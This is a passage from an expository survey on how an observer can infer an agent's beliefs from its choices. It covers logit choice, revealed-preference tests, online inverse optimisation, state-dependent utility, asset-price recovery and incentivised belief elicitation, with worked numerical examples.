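| 2 | 37.5% | 73% | 27% | 5% |

At this one price, an agent that is fairly sure of rain but careless behaves exactly like one that is less sure but more careful. Any belief above 25% fits the behaviour, given the right precision. The neighbour had already inferred a belief above 25% from seeing a perfect optimiser carry the umbrella once, and has learned nothing more about the belief from months of watching at one price.

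Observing choices at a second price separates the pairs. Under the logit rule, the log odds of taking the umbrella fall linearly as the price rises. The steepness of the line is the precision, and the agent takes the umbrella half the time when the price is 4*p*. Choices at two prices are enough to fix the line, and choices at a third can be used to check that it is straight. Estimating these choice rates takes a fair amount of data. Over ten offers at price 2, an agent with a belief of 50% would take the umbrella five times on average and one with a belief of 37.5% about three times, but the first would take it three times or fewer in 17% of such runs. The method also assumes that the agent is equally careful at every price, which is doubtful if people think harder about expensive umbrellas.

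Variety also helps when the observer wants to infer preferences rather than beliefs. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) points out that choices between guaranteed payoffs reveal little, while choices among enough different lotteries can identify a decision-maker's preferences. It finds that this often works even for people whose decisions are not optimal under any preferences of the assumed kind.

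*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites studies that used the logit rule to explain how people bet and which adverts they look at. It also gives a theoretical reason for the rule: an agent that starts out indifferent and has limited energy for finding out which actions are good will choose by this rule.

The best-known objection, which Gérard Debreu raised in 1960, concerns duplicates. If the stall offers a red umbrella and an otherwise identical blue one, the rule counts them as two actions, and the chance of taking an umbrella at price 1 rises from 73% to 84%. A choice of two colours presumably doesn't make real customers want an umbrella more. An observer therefore has to decide what counts as a separate action before fitting the rule, and the inferred belief depends on that decision.

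Noise in the action is also different from error in the belief. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) gives them separate parameters, one for how flexibly the agent turns its view of the world into action and others for how that view is biased. This doesn't guarantee that an observer can tell the two apart, as the table shows, but it does stop the observer from treating every odd choice as a slip. Sometimes the setting also helps, because the agent's goal can be taken as known. Rawat and Rust describe research that assumed professional tennis players want to win, and could therefore recover their beliefs about how serve direction affects their chance of winning the game.

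### Does any optimiser fit?

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the agent's utilities. If it doesn't, it may first want to check whether any optimiser could have made the agent's choices.

Suppose the agent can buy two kinds of ticket, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it stays dry. On the first day a rain ticket costs 2 and a dry ticket costs 1, and the agent buys four rain tickets and two dry ones for 10. On the second day the prices are reversed, and it buys two rain tickets and four dry ones, again for 10. Each day it could have bought the other day's basket for 8. It has therefore shown a strict preference for each basket over the other, which no utility function that increases with the number of tickets can explain.

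This is the kind of cycle that Afriat's theorem rules out. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives the theorem in a form that a computer can check. The purchases fit some increasing utility function if and only if the observer can find a number *U* and a positive number λ for each day such that, for every pair of days *s* and *k*,

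*U*ₛ ≤ *U*ₖ + λₖ × (cost of day *s*'s basket at day *k*'s prices − amount spent on day *k*).

Here *U* is the utility of that day's basket and λ is the value of an extra unit of money. For the two baskets above, the inequalities require *U*₂ ≤ *U*₁ − 2λ₁ and *U*₁ ≤ *U*₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible. With *N* days, checking the inequalities is a linear programme with 2*N* unknowns, and any solution also gives a utility function that fits the choices. Krishnamurthy uses this test to find out whether an enemy radar is optimising something, by probing it with a drone's manoeuvres and watching how it responds.

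The theorem implies that if any increasing utility function fits the purchases, a continuous and concave one does too. A finite record of purchases therefore can never show that the agent's utility lacks those properties.

If the agent instead buys eight rain tickets and ten dry ones on the second day, for 28, the cycle disappears, because this basket would have cost 26 on the first day, when the agent spent only 10. The inequalities now have a solution, such as *U*₁ = 0, *U*₂ = 20, λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1, so the agent passes Afriat's test. But it can't be a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser, whatever it believes about the weather.

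A risk-averse agent values an extra unit of money less the more it already has. It buys each kind of ticket until the extra utility from one more, weighted by the probability that the ticket pays out, equals λ times its price. On the first day the agent held more rain tickets than dry ones, so an extra unit of money was worth no more to it in rain than in dry weather. It paid twice as much per rain ticket, so it must have thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. By the same reasoning, the second day requires *p* ≤ 1/3. The observer got both bounds without knowing the utility function, but had to assume that the agent's other wealth doesn't depend on the weather.

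Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, extended this reasoning to any finite list of purchases with any number of states. Their condition, the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility, uses pairs of unequal payoffs from the data. The observer chooses pairs so that each state, and each day, appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones, then divides the price of the larger payoff in each pair by the price of the smaller and multiplies the ratios together. The axiom requires that the product never exceed 1. The balancing makes the unknown probabilities and the λs cancel, which leaves only the values of extra money, and these are lower for the larger payoffs. In the example, the pairs are four rain tickets against two dry ones on the first day and ten dry tickets against eight rain ones on the second. Both price ratios are 2, so their product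 is 4 and the agent fails the axiom.

*New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) gives a similar dataset, which fits some utility function but not expected utility. Assuming risk aversion changes the test, as Echenique and Saito (2015) explain in a supplement. Concavity adds no further restriction in Afriat's setting, but here it tightened the first bound to 2/3.

Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020), in *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty*, developed a test called Generalized Restriction of Infinite Domains, which can be used without assuming that the agent dislikes risk. The observer considers only baskets made up of amounts that appear in the data, plus zero, and checks whether some belief and some increasing utility for those amounts would make each purchase at least as good as every such basket the agent could afford. In the example, one comparison a day is enough.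 On the first day the agent bought four rain tickets and two dry ones, although two rain tickets and four dry ones would have cost less, so it must think rain more likely than not. On the second day, swapping the numbers would again have cost less, but this time the agent's choice implies that it thinks rain less likely than not. These beliefs contradict each other, so the agent fails the test even if it likes risk. When the belief is unknown, the general test is harder to compute than Afriat's, because it multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown utilities.

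All of these tests are pass or fail, and one slip can make an agent fail. Polisson and colleagues therefore also measure the size of a violation with Afriat's efficiency index. The observer counts an alternative as affordable only if it cost less than some fraction of what the agent spent, and the index is the largest fraction at which the data pass. The second day's swap cost 26 when the agent spent 28, so this agent's index is at most 93%. The index needs to be reported with a measure of how easily random purchases would pass, because a low enough fraction removes every comparison. *Revealed Rationality* makes the same point about a relaxed version of Echenique and Saito's axiom, which any data satisfy once the fraction reaches zero.

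*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) instead measures how much the agent's belief would have to vary from one purchase to the next. For the ticket buyer, the odds of rain would have to fall by a factor of four overnight. A mistake that large would be unusual, but a new weather forecast could easily change the odds that much, so the size of a violation is weak evidence about its cause. Some agents may also fail the test because they have no single belief. Under maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989, a cautious agent considers several beliefs and judges each action by the belief that gives it the lowest expected utility.

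### Learning from a stream of choices

In online inverse optimisation, the observer has to act on its estimate while it is still learning. In each round, it recommends an option from a new menu and then sees what the agent chooses. In *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compare this to a medical resident who learns by watching a senior doctor but never hears the reasons for a decision. The observer's regret is the total loss in the agent's utility from following the observer's recommendations instead of the agent's own choices.

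Most of this work is about learning what an agent wants. Each option has *d* attributes, and the agent values the option by a weighted sum of these attributes, with fixed weights that the observer doesn't know. The same mathematics applies to learning the agent's beliefs if the observer knows each option's payoff in every state, measured in the agent's own utility. The payoffs then replace the attributes, and the agent's probabilities for the states replace the weights.

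A typical method corrects the observer's estimate after each disagreement. Suppose the observer recommended the bet on horse 1, which pays (6, 0, 0), but the agent bet on horse 2, which pays (0, 6, 0). Subtracting the first bet's payoffs from the second's gives (−6, 6, 0). The observer moves its estimate in that direction, raising the probability that horse 2 wins and lowering the probability that horse 1 does. Cai and colleagues' method takes shorter steps in directions it has already explored.

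The guarantees have improved quickly. The regret of the first methods, from 2017, could grow with the square root of the number of rounds *T*. In 2021 Gollapudi and colleagues reduced the growth to *d* times the logarithm of *T*, but their method becomes very slow when *T* is large. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) matched that bound with a method whose computation per round doesn't increase with *T*. In September 2026, Cai and colleagues gave an efficient method whose total regret stays below a multiple of *d* however long the process runs. (An AI system called Cogentic found the proof from a single prompt.) The same month, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduced the bound to a multiple of √*d*. No method can improve on √*d* growth in general, because an adversary can offer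 *d* pairs of options, each of which depends on a different weight, and the observer can only guess each time. But Sakaue's multiple was about two million, and the method wasn't proven to run in a practical amount of time. In October, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) achieved a total regret below 13√*d* in polynomial time.

This last bound applies to beliefs directly. It assumes that the list of weights has length at most 1 (the square root of the sum of squares), which is true of every list of probabilities. With three horses and payoff lists of length at most 6, following the recommendations would cost less than about 135 units in total, however many races are run. But the method doesn't force the estimate to be a valid belief, so it may include negative "probabilities".

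*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) fixes this by keeping every estimate within the set of possible beliefs. It also uses the smaller size of this set to replace the √*d* in the bound with log(*d* + 1). With a thousand states, that factor is about 7 instead of 32, although the paper doesn't specify the constant in front. The adversary's trick no longer applies because it relies on weights that can be negative.

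*Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) proves instead that the observer makes only finitely many wrong recommendations. This result also covers weights that are probabilities, but applying it to beliefs would require payoffs in whole units within fixed limits and an agent that always has a single best option.

These methods also handle mistakes better than consistent sets do. Cai and colleagues' bound holds as long as the agent's choice in each round is at least as good as the recommendation, even if it isn't optimal. Sakaue's November paper drops even that condition. If the agent loses *D* in total through its own mistakes, they add only about √*D* to the bound on the regret, measured against what the agent actually did. If the agent keeps making small mistakes forever, *D* grows in proportion to *T*, so the bound grows like √*T* and the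 average regret per round still goes to zero. The refusal at 0.4 that emptied the consistent set would have little effect here.

None of these bounds covers an agent whose belief changes from round to round, because they all compare the observer with one fixed list of weights. A low regret also doesn't mean that the observer has found the belief, because, as Cai and colleagues note, no data can separate objectives that lead to the same choices. If the stall always charges 1, an observer who thinks the agent's *p* is 30% and one who thinks it is 90% will both recommend the umbrella every day. If the agent's true belief is 60%, both will have zero regret.

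## Why choices mix up belief and desire

In the race with three horses, a bet on horse 1 showed that the agent gave it at least a 1/3 chance of winning. That conclusion relied on knowing what each payoff was worth to the agent. Suppose the observer knows only the sums of money, 6 for a winning bet and 2 for staying out. Suppose also that the agent has promised to buy horse 1 if it wins. The purchase would leave the agent so short of cash that money would be worth five times as much to it as after any other result.

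If the agent gives horse 1 a 10% chance and the others 45% each, a bet on horse 1 is worth 6 × 5 × 10% = 3 to it. A bet on horse 2 is worth 6 × 45% = 2.7, and keeping the money is worth 2.8. So the agent bets on the horse it thinks least likely to win.

An observer who hasn't heard about the promise can rule out only the beliefs that give horse 1 no chance, because any other belief would make the bet optimal under some pattern of needs. The consistent set therefore grows from 39% of the triangle to all of it except the edge where horse 1 can't win.

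### Why more choices don't help

Economists call utility state-dependent when the same prize is worth different amounts in different states. Write *pᵢ* for the agent's probability of state *i*, and *uᵢ*(*x*) for the utility of getting *x* in that state. With *K* states, an action that pays *xᵢ* in each state *i* has an expected utility of

*p*₁*u*₁(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*₂(*x*₂) + … + *pₖuₖ*(*xₖ*).

Probability and utility enter this sum only as a product. Now pick any other probabilities *q*₁ to *qₖ*, all positive and adding up to 1, and replace each utility by

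*vᵢ*(*x*) = (*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*) × *uᵢ*(*x*).

Then *qᵢvᵢ*(*x*) = *pᵢuᵢ*(*x*) in every state, so every action has the same expected utility as before. An agent with the new belief and utilities would make the same choice from every menu. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives this proof and concludes that choices do not reveal which belief the agent holds, among all those that give every state a positive probability.

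In earlier sections, each extra choice could narrow down the agent's belief, but here even a complete record of choices wouldn't. Baccelli (2021) notes in *Expected Utility in 3D* that an observer could assign the same belief to every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms, such as the belief that all states are equally likely. The observer would then attribute every difference in the agents' behaviour to a difference in what they want.

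Choices may not even show whether the agent thinks a state is possible. An agent ignores its payoff in a state if it is certain the state won't occur, but also if it thinks the state is quite likely and wouldn't care about money if it happened. If the payoff in a state affects the agent's choices, the observer can conclude that the agent gives the state a probability above zero. Otherwise, the observer can conclude only that this probability is below 1.

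The observer can still learn more about the agent's desires than about its beliefs. Rescaling multiplies all the utilities in a state by the same number, so it doesn't change which prizes the agent prefers in that state or how much risk it will take there. But the observer can't learn how much the agent values a prize in one state compared with the same prize in another.

### Expecting an injury or dreading it

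Somebody who buys health insurance may think an injury is likely, or may think it unlikely but very costly. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, uses this case to show that purchases alone can't separate the two explanations. Here is a version with numbers, in which money is worth 1 per unit to both buyers if they stay healthy:

| | Chance of injury | Worth of money if injured | Injury: chance × worth | Health: chance × worth |
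|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects an injury | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Dreads an injury | 4% | 6 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

For both buyers, the product for health is four times the product for injury. So each will buy any policy that pays at least 4 after an injury, net of the premium, for every 1 of premium. If they are equally risk-averse, they will still agree about every policy.

The agent in the second row buys insurance because money would be more useful to it after an injury, perhaps to pay for a carer. Dread in the ordinary sense would not by itself give it a reason to insure. Suppose an injury would lower its utility by 1,000 however much money it had. It would lose that 1,000 with or without a policy, so the loss cancels out of every comparison between the two.

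The mixture can also make an agent seem to think an outcome is less likely than she does. For example, an expert on a foreign country's politics might think a candidate has a 50% chance of winning. She despises him, and money would be worth only half as much to her if he won. A client who wants to know his chances offers her a ticket that pays 100 if he wins. Multiplying each outcome's probability by the relative value of money to her gives 0.25 for a win and 0.5 for a defeat, so she will pay at most 100 × 0.25/0.75, or about 33, for the ticket. The client assumes that money is worth the same to her either way, and concludes that she thinks the candidate has a 1/3 chance.

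In Baccelli's own version, the expert believes that the candidate will win, but thinks his win would be such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. She would refuse the ticket at any price above zero, so someone inferring her beliefs from her bets would conclude that she gives him no chance.

### Aumann's objection and Savage's reply

*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published 1987) illustrates this problem with a man who loves his wife and learns that she needs a dangerous operation. He can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss. Even if he thinks she has an even chance, he may prefer to bet on her survival, because the money would mean little to him without her. Savage's method would then put his belief that she will survive above 50%.

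Savage replied that the example was wrong to describe the outcomes as sums of money. The man is choosing between outcomes such as "100 dollars and my wife is alive" and "100 dollars and my wife is dead", and there is nothing odd about valuing those differently.

This kind of redescription is often sensible. Karni and Schmeidler (1991) point out in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* that someone out for a stroll may prefer having an umbrella if it rains and not having one if the sun shines. The trouble goes away once the outcomes are described as getting wet and staying dry. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) discusses a similar case from Savage's book, in which a woman has to choose between buying a bathing suit and a tennis racquet before she knows where a picnic will be. Savage counted things like sitting on a beach with a useless racquet while one's friends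 swim as outcomes, rather than owning the racquet.

However, Savage's method needs acts that give the same outcome in every state, because the observer learns about probabilities by moving a fixed prize from one state to another. Such acts are impossible when the outcomes include the state. One of them would have to give the man "100 dollars and my wife is alive" even if the operation kills her. Savage accepted this in his reply to Aumann, and said he could imagine the wife dying in the medical sense and still returning to her husband in good health. Gaifman and Liu find the same difficulty in Savage's example of a cook who has five good eggs and a sixth that may be rotten. A constant act would have to produce a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten.

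Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state, are enough to derive Savage's result for problems with finitely many events, acts and outcomes. Most of the implausible constant acts are therefore no longer needed. But the observer still has to assume that the better of the two outcomes is better by the same amount in every state, which is the assumption Aumann questioned.

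Baccelli also objects that if every difference between states is redescribed as a difference between outcomes, utility can never depend on the state. Yet Savage stated his axioms as conditions that an agent's preferences might fail to meet, and insurance economists routinely assume that the usefulness of money depends on health.

Ramsey's older method has the same gap. He looked for an event that the agent gives a probability of one half. His followers identify such an event by checking that, for any prizes *x* and *y*, the agent doesn't mind whether it gets *x* if the event happens and *y* if it doesn't, or the reverse. But an agent that gives the event a probability of 1/3, and values every prize twice as much if it happens, wouldn't mind either.

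### Four versions of Mr Smith

Baccelli uses four versions of Aumann's husband, who became known as Mr Smith, to find out how much Savage's axioms can detect. In each version, Mr Smith has a definite belief about the operation, and his utility for a sum *x* is *x* if his wife lives. The versions differ in his utility for money if she dies.

Two of Savage's axioms are supposed to keep utility independent of the state. P3 requires in particular that an agent who prefers one prize to another also prefers it within any event whose payoffs affect the agent's choices. P4, mentioned earlier, requires that the size of the prize not affect which event the agent ranks as more likely.

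| If his wife dies, Mr Smith is | Utility of *x* then | His belief that the operation fails | Axiom broken | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | P4 | A ranking of events that changes with the stakes |
| ascetic | −*x* | 1/3 | P3 | Failure is less likely than an impossible event |
| devastated | the same for every *x* | 1/2 | none | Failure has a probability of 0 |
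| downhearted | *x*/2 | 1/2 | none | Failure has a probability of 1/3 |

The cautious Mr Smith would give up his ambitious projects without his wife's support, so large sums would be worth much less to him. Suppose a prize of x is worth √x to him if the operation fails and x if it succeeds. He can bet that the operation fails, which he thinks 50% likely, or that it succeeds and a one-in-five draw also comes up, which he thinks 10% likely. If the prize is 100, the first bet is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to him and the second is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he picks the second. If the prize is 9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he picks the first. An observer who assumes that he bets on the event he thinks more likely will therefore reach contradictory conclusions from the two choices. Karni and Schmeidler construct a similar violation with life insurance, where the policyholder is more averse to risk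 in the event of death.

If his wife died, the ascetic Mr Smith would turn to prayer and find money a burden. Overall he still prefers more money, because he thinks she will probably live. But he would rather hold a ticket that pays on an impossible event than one that pays if the operation fails. No event can be less probable than an impossible one, so here too the observer can see that his preference doesn't reflect probability alone. This Mr Smith breaks P3 but satisfies P4, so P3 is not a weaker demand than P4, although economists often describe it that way.

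In the other two versions, Mr Smith's choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the theorem derives a unique probability from them, and nothing in the choices shows that it is wrong. In one version, he would be devastated if the operation failed and wouldn't care about money at all, so he never bets on failure. In the other, he would be downhearted and enjoy everything half as much, so he bets like the political expert. If he were a surgeon and his wife relied on his bets for his professional opinion before agreeing to the operation, she would be too optimistic in both cases.

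An observer can therefore detect state-dependent utility from choices only if a change of state alters the shape of the agent's utility, as it does for the cautious and ascetic husbands. If the change only scales the utility up or down, as it does for the downhearted husband, no number of observed bets will reveal the dependence.

### What counts as the same prize

Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only if some prizes are worth the same in every state. In *State-Dependent Utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) used an example with currencies to show that the probability depends on which prizes the observer assumes have this constant value.

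Suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if the government wins an election and 200 yen if it loses. An agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the government wins and one that pays 100 dollars if it loses. An observer who assumes that 100 dollars is worth the same to the agent in either case concludes that the agent thinks the government has a 50% chance of winning.

Another observer offers tickets that pay in yen. A payout of 10,000 yen is worth 100 dollars if the government wins but only 50 if it loses. The agent therefore prefers the ticket on a win, and is indifferent only when the ticket on a loss pays 20,000 yen against 10,000 on a win. If these sums are small enough that twice the money is twice as good, an observer who assumes a yen is worth the same whoever wins concludes that the agent thinks the government has a 2/3 chance of winning.

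Each observer can apply Savage's theorem and get a unique answer. They can't settle their disagreement with more bets, because every bet in yen is also a bet in dollars. They would have to know in which currency, if either, a given sum is equally valuable to the agent whoever wins. They can't infer this from the agent's bets, though the agent may know it.

### Beliefs in market prices

Asset prices mix up belief and desire in the same way. Take a ticket that pays 1 next year if the economy is in a slump. Investors will pay more for it if they think a slump is likely, but also if they expect to be poor in a slump and to need the money. Suppose the economy is always in either a boom or a slump, and tickets on next year's state cost:

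| State today | Pays 1 in a boom | Pays 1 in a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | 0.81 | 0.135 |
| Slump | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Dividing each price by the total for its row removes the effect of interest. The result is a 14% chance of a slump if today is a boom, and 50% if today is a slump. Economists call these risk-neutral probabilities. They are what investors would believe if money were worth the same to them in every state, but there is little reason to think it is.

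Stephen Ross (2015) found a way to go further in *The Recovery Theorem*. He assumed that the worth of money depends only on the state the economy is in, so that

price = patience × (worth of money next year / worth of money now) × probability,

where patience is a fixed discount for waiting a year. In the example this leaves four unknowns, which are the patience, the worth of money in a slump compared with a boom, and the chance of a slump after each state. There are also four prices. Only one solution has no negative numbers in it. Patience is 0.9, money is worth 1.5 times as much in a slump, and the chance of a slump is 10% after a boom and 40% after a slump. Ross proved that the solution is unique for any finite number of states, as long as the economy can eventually get from each state to every other.

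Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2016) replied in *Misspecified Recovery* that the assumption excludes lasting change. If the economy grows, people in a boom ten years from now will be richer than people in a boom today, so an extra dollar will be worth less to them even though the state is the same. A slump may also leave people poorer for good. Ross's calculation still produces probabilities in these cases, but these reflect investors' long-run fears as well as their beliefs.

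For example, the boom prices in the table also fit investors who put the chance of a slump at only 5%. Money would have to be worth three times as much to them if the slump came, because of the lasting damage, and about 5% less if the boom continued and made them richer. Borovička and colleagues showed that many standard models of asset prices contain lasting effects large enough to matter. Ross's mathematics is correct, but it relies on his assumption to separate belief from desire, and that assumption looks doubtful for a growing economy.

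### Caution that looks like pessimism

Each agent discussed so far in this section has one definite belief. An agent that follows the maxmin rule has several, and judges each option by the belief that gives it the lowest expected utility. An observer can therefore mistake the agent's caution about unknown odds for a single pessimistic belief.

Suppose an agent setting out for a walk thinks the chance of rain is between 10% and 40%, and judges each option by its worst case. As before, getting wet is as bad for it as losing 4. Without an umbrella, its worst case is a 40% chance of rain, which gives an expected loss of 1.6. It will therefore pay up to 1.6 to hire an umbrella, just as it would if it were sure the chance was 40%. On another day, the agent is staying indoors, where it won't get wet, and a friend offers it a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The worst case for a ticket holder is a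 10% chance of rain, so the agent will pay at most 0.1. It seems to put the chance of rain at 40% when hiring an umbrella and at 10% when buying a ticket.

Observing both choices helps, because no single belief explains them if the utilities are right. An agent that really was pessimistic would have paid 0.4 for the ticket. But many agents make choices of only one kind. An observer who sees them buy protection but never bet can't tell how much of their apparent belief is caution.

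An observer who already knows the evidence the agent relies on can instead measure its caution. *Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) does this for the operator of a power grid. The operator has past data on demand and on wind and solar output, but it also guards against every probability distribution within a certain distance of those data. That distance measures its caution. Li and colleagues put the operator's schedule into the KKT conditions and solve for the distance. They prove that the solution is unique and show when it equals the operator's true level of caution. A power company could use the result to predict how the market will clear and to bid more profitably.

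The method works only if the company has the same data as the operator and knows every other number in the operator's problem. The operator's caution must also have affected its schedule. In effect, Li and colleagues assume the centre of the operator's range of beliefs to find its width. If the company were wrong about which data the operator trusts, it would mistake the difference in data for caution or boldness.

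### Goals and mistakes

A chess player who loses may have wanted to win but played badly, or may have lost on purpose. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) formalised this ambiguity by splitting an agent into a reward, which is what it wants, and a planner, which is whatever procedure turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's errors, including any false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

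A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and they found that simplicity favours the wrong answers. Three explanations are always about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The agent plans perfectly, and wants to do exactly what it does.
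- The agent plans as badly as possible, and wants the opposite.
- The agent wants nothing, and just follows a rule.

Each of these explanations takes hardly more code than a description of the behaviour itself. The explanation most people would accept, in which the agent has ordinary goals and makes some mistakes, is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and the behaviour doesn't contain that information.

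The theorem applies to an observer who considers every possible planner, but no observer needs to consider them all. An observer who uses the logit rule, for example, assumes that the agent makes mistakes but picks worse actions less often, which rules out an agent that plans as badly as possible. People also infer one another's goals fairly well every day. But the observer needs something other than the agent's choices to rule out planners, such as knowledge of the mistakes people usually make.

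### When the mixture matters

Many predictions don't require separating belief from desire. If the client only wants to know which bets the political expert will accept, it is enough to treat her as someone who gives the candidate a 1/3 chance of winning and values money equally whether the candidate wins or loses.

The client's wrong belief still gives the right price after news arrives. Suppose a new poll gives a result that is three times as likely if the candidate is going to win. The expert's belief rises from 50% to 75%, and the client's rises from 1/3 to 60%. The expert still values money half as much if he wins, so her products are now 0.375 for a win and 0.25 for a defeat. She will therefore pay up to 60 for a ticket that pays 100, which is the price the client's belief implies. Karni and Schmeidler show that, in general, two different starting beliefs that fit the same choices lead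 to different beliefs after the evidence but still imply the same choices.

Nau, a decision theorist at Duke University, treats betting rates for money as the observable part of belief. He argues that an observer can update these rates without knowing the agent's "true" probabilities, provided the agent has no stake in how the evidence turns out and no influence over it. Karni and Schmeidler propose a similar definition of subjective probability. They scale the utilities so that, at the agent's present wealth, an extra unit of money is worth the same in every state. With these probabilities, a risk-averse agent will put some money into a risky asset exactly when its expected return is higher than the safe asset's. They warn that these probabilities need not match what the agent believes, and that they can change with the agent's wealth even when there is no news. A client who measured the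 expert's betting rate might have to measure it again after the expert inherits a fortune.

The distinction matters when the observer wants to use the belief in its own decisions. The client with money at stake in the election needs the expert's 50%, and her betting rate of 1/3 would mislead him. Baccelli points out that insurers are often in a similar position with rare catastrophes, because they have little data and rely on expert opinion. He therefore rejects the suggestion that observers should settle for the products and stop trying to separate them.

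Telling beliefs from desires also matters to anyone who wants to change what people do. Mononen gives the example of a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. If people don't wear them because they think only reckless drivers crash, the government should tell them about the risks. If people find the belts uncomfortable, it should get manufacturers to design more comfortable ones.

The two insurance buyers would also respond differently to information. Suppose both believe a trusted agency's announcement that the chance of injury is 4%. The buyer who dreaded an injury already thought so and keeps buying. The one who had put the chance at 20% now wants a policy that pays 24 for every 1 of premium, where 4 used to be enough, and will probably cancel. The insurer couldn't have predicted from their past purchases which customer would leave.

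## Ways to separate belief from desire

Savage knew that bets could not show how much an agent values money in each state. He told Aumann the problem was serious, but that he would live with it "until something better comes along". Economists have since proposed several remedies. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, notes that none has become standard, largely because they need complex and cumbersome data.

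### Paying for an honest answer

Instead of watching an agent bet, a researcher can ask it what it believes. An agent with nothing at stake may not bother to think, or may have a reason to lie, so economists usually pay for the answer. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) cites evidence that people give better answers when they are paid, and that payments designed to reward honesty work best.

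The design of the payment matters because some natural payment rules reward exaggeration. Suppose an observer pays the agent 1 for each percentage point it assigned to the outcome that occurs. An agent that thinks rain is 60% likely expects 52 from an honest report (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40), but 60 from reporting 100% (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0).

The quadratic scoring rule avoids this by charging a penalty that grows with the square of the error. For a reported probability of rain *r*, the agent receives

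- 100 − 100(1 − *r*)² if it rains
- 100 − 100*r*² if it stays dry.

If the agent's belief is *p*, its expected penalty is 100 times

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't contain *r*, so the agent can't change it. The term before it is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so no other report is as good as the honest one. The same argument works for any number of states.

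This proof assumes that the agent wants the highest expected payment. A risk-averse agent also wants the two possible payments to be close together, and it can bring them closer by reporting a probability nearer 50%. Suppose an agent thinks rain is 80% likely and its utility is the square root of the payment. Reporting 80% would pay it 96 if it rains and 36 if it doesn't. It prefers to report about 74%, which pays roughly 93 if it rains and 46 if it doesn't.

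Outside stakes distort the report even if the agent is indifferent to risk. Suppose money is worth *k* times as much to the agent in one state as in the other. The penalty in that state then counts *k* times as much, and the best report satisfies

*r*/(1 − *r*) = *k* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

The political expert in the previous section thinks the candidate has a 50% chance of winning, and money is worth half as much to her if he wins. Her best report under a scoring rule is 1/3, the same wrong number that her bets imply. As Tsakas points out, choosing such a report amounts to choosing one bet from a menu of bets, so the rescaling argument applies to reports too.

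A stake can also come from something the agent owns. A financial analyst who holds a company's shares will be richer if the price rises. If she is risk-averse, the observer's payment would be worth less to her then, so she reports a lower chance of a rise than she believes. An approach from 1999 uses ever larger payments, which are meant to outweigh such stakes. It assumes the utility of money has a limit in each state, and it requires either a huge budget or imaginary money.

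### What people do when they see the payments

Economists have a method, the binarised scoring rule, that in theory stops risk aversion from distorting reported beliefs. It rewards accuracy with a higher chance of winning a fixed prize instead of with more money. Because the agent either wins the prize or doesn't, an expected-utility maximiser wants the best chance of winning, however much it dislikes risk.

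Danz and colleagues tested this rule with students at the University of Pittsburgh. The experimenters picked a red urn or a blue urn at random and told the students how likely red was, for example 8 in 10. The students then reported the chance of red, with a prize of $8 at stake. If red is 80% likely, their chances of winning are:

| Reported chance of red | If red | If blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
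| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The students only had to repeat a number they had just read, but 41.5% of their reports were false when they could see the payment details. When the true chance was not 50%, more than half of the false reports lay between the true chance and 50%.

About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment, and the versions differed in what the students knew about the payments:

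| What the students knew | False reports | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the rule | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that an accurate report gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

In another version, students started without the details but saw the chance of winning they had earned after each round. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Confusion about the task would have affected every version, so the payments themselves were causing most of the false reports.

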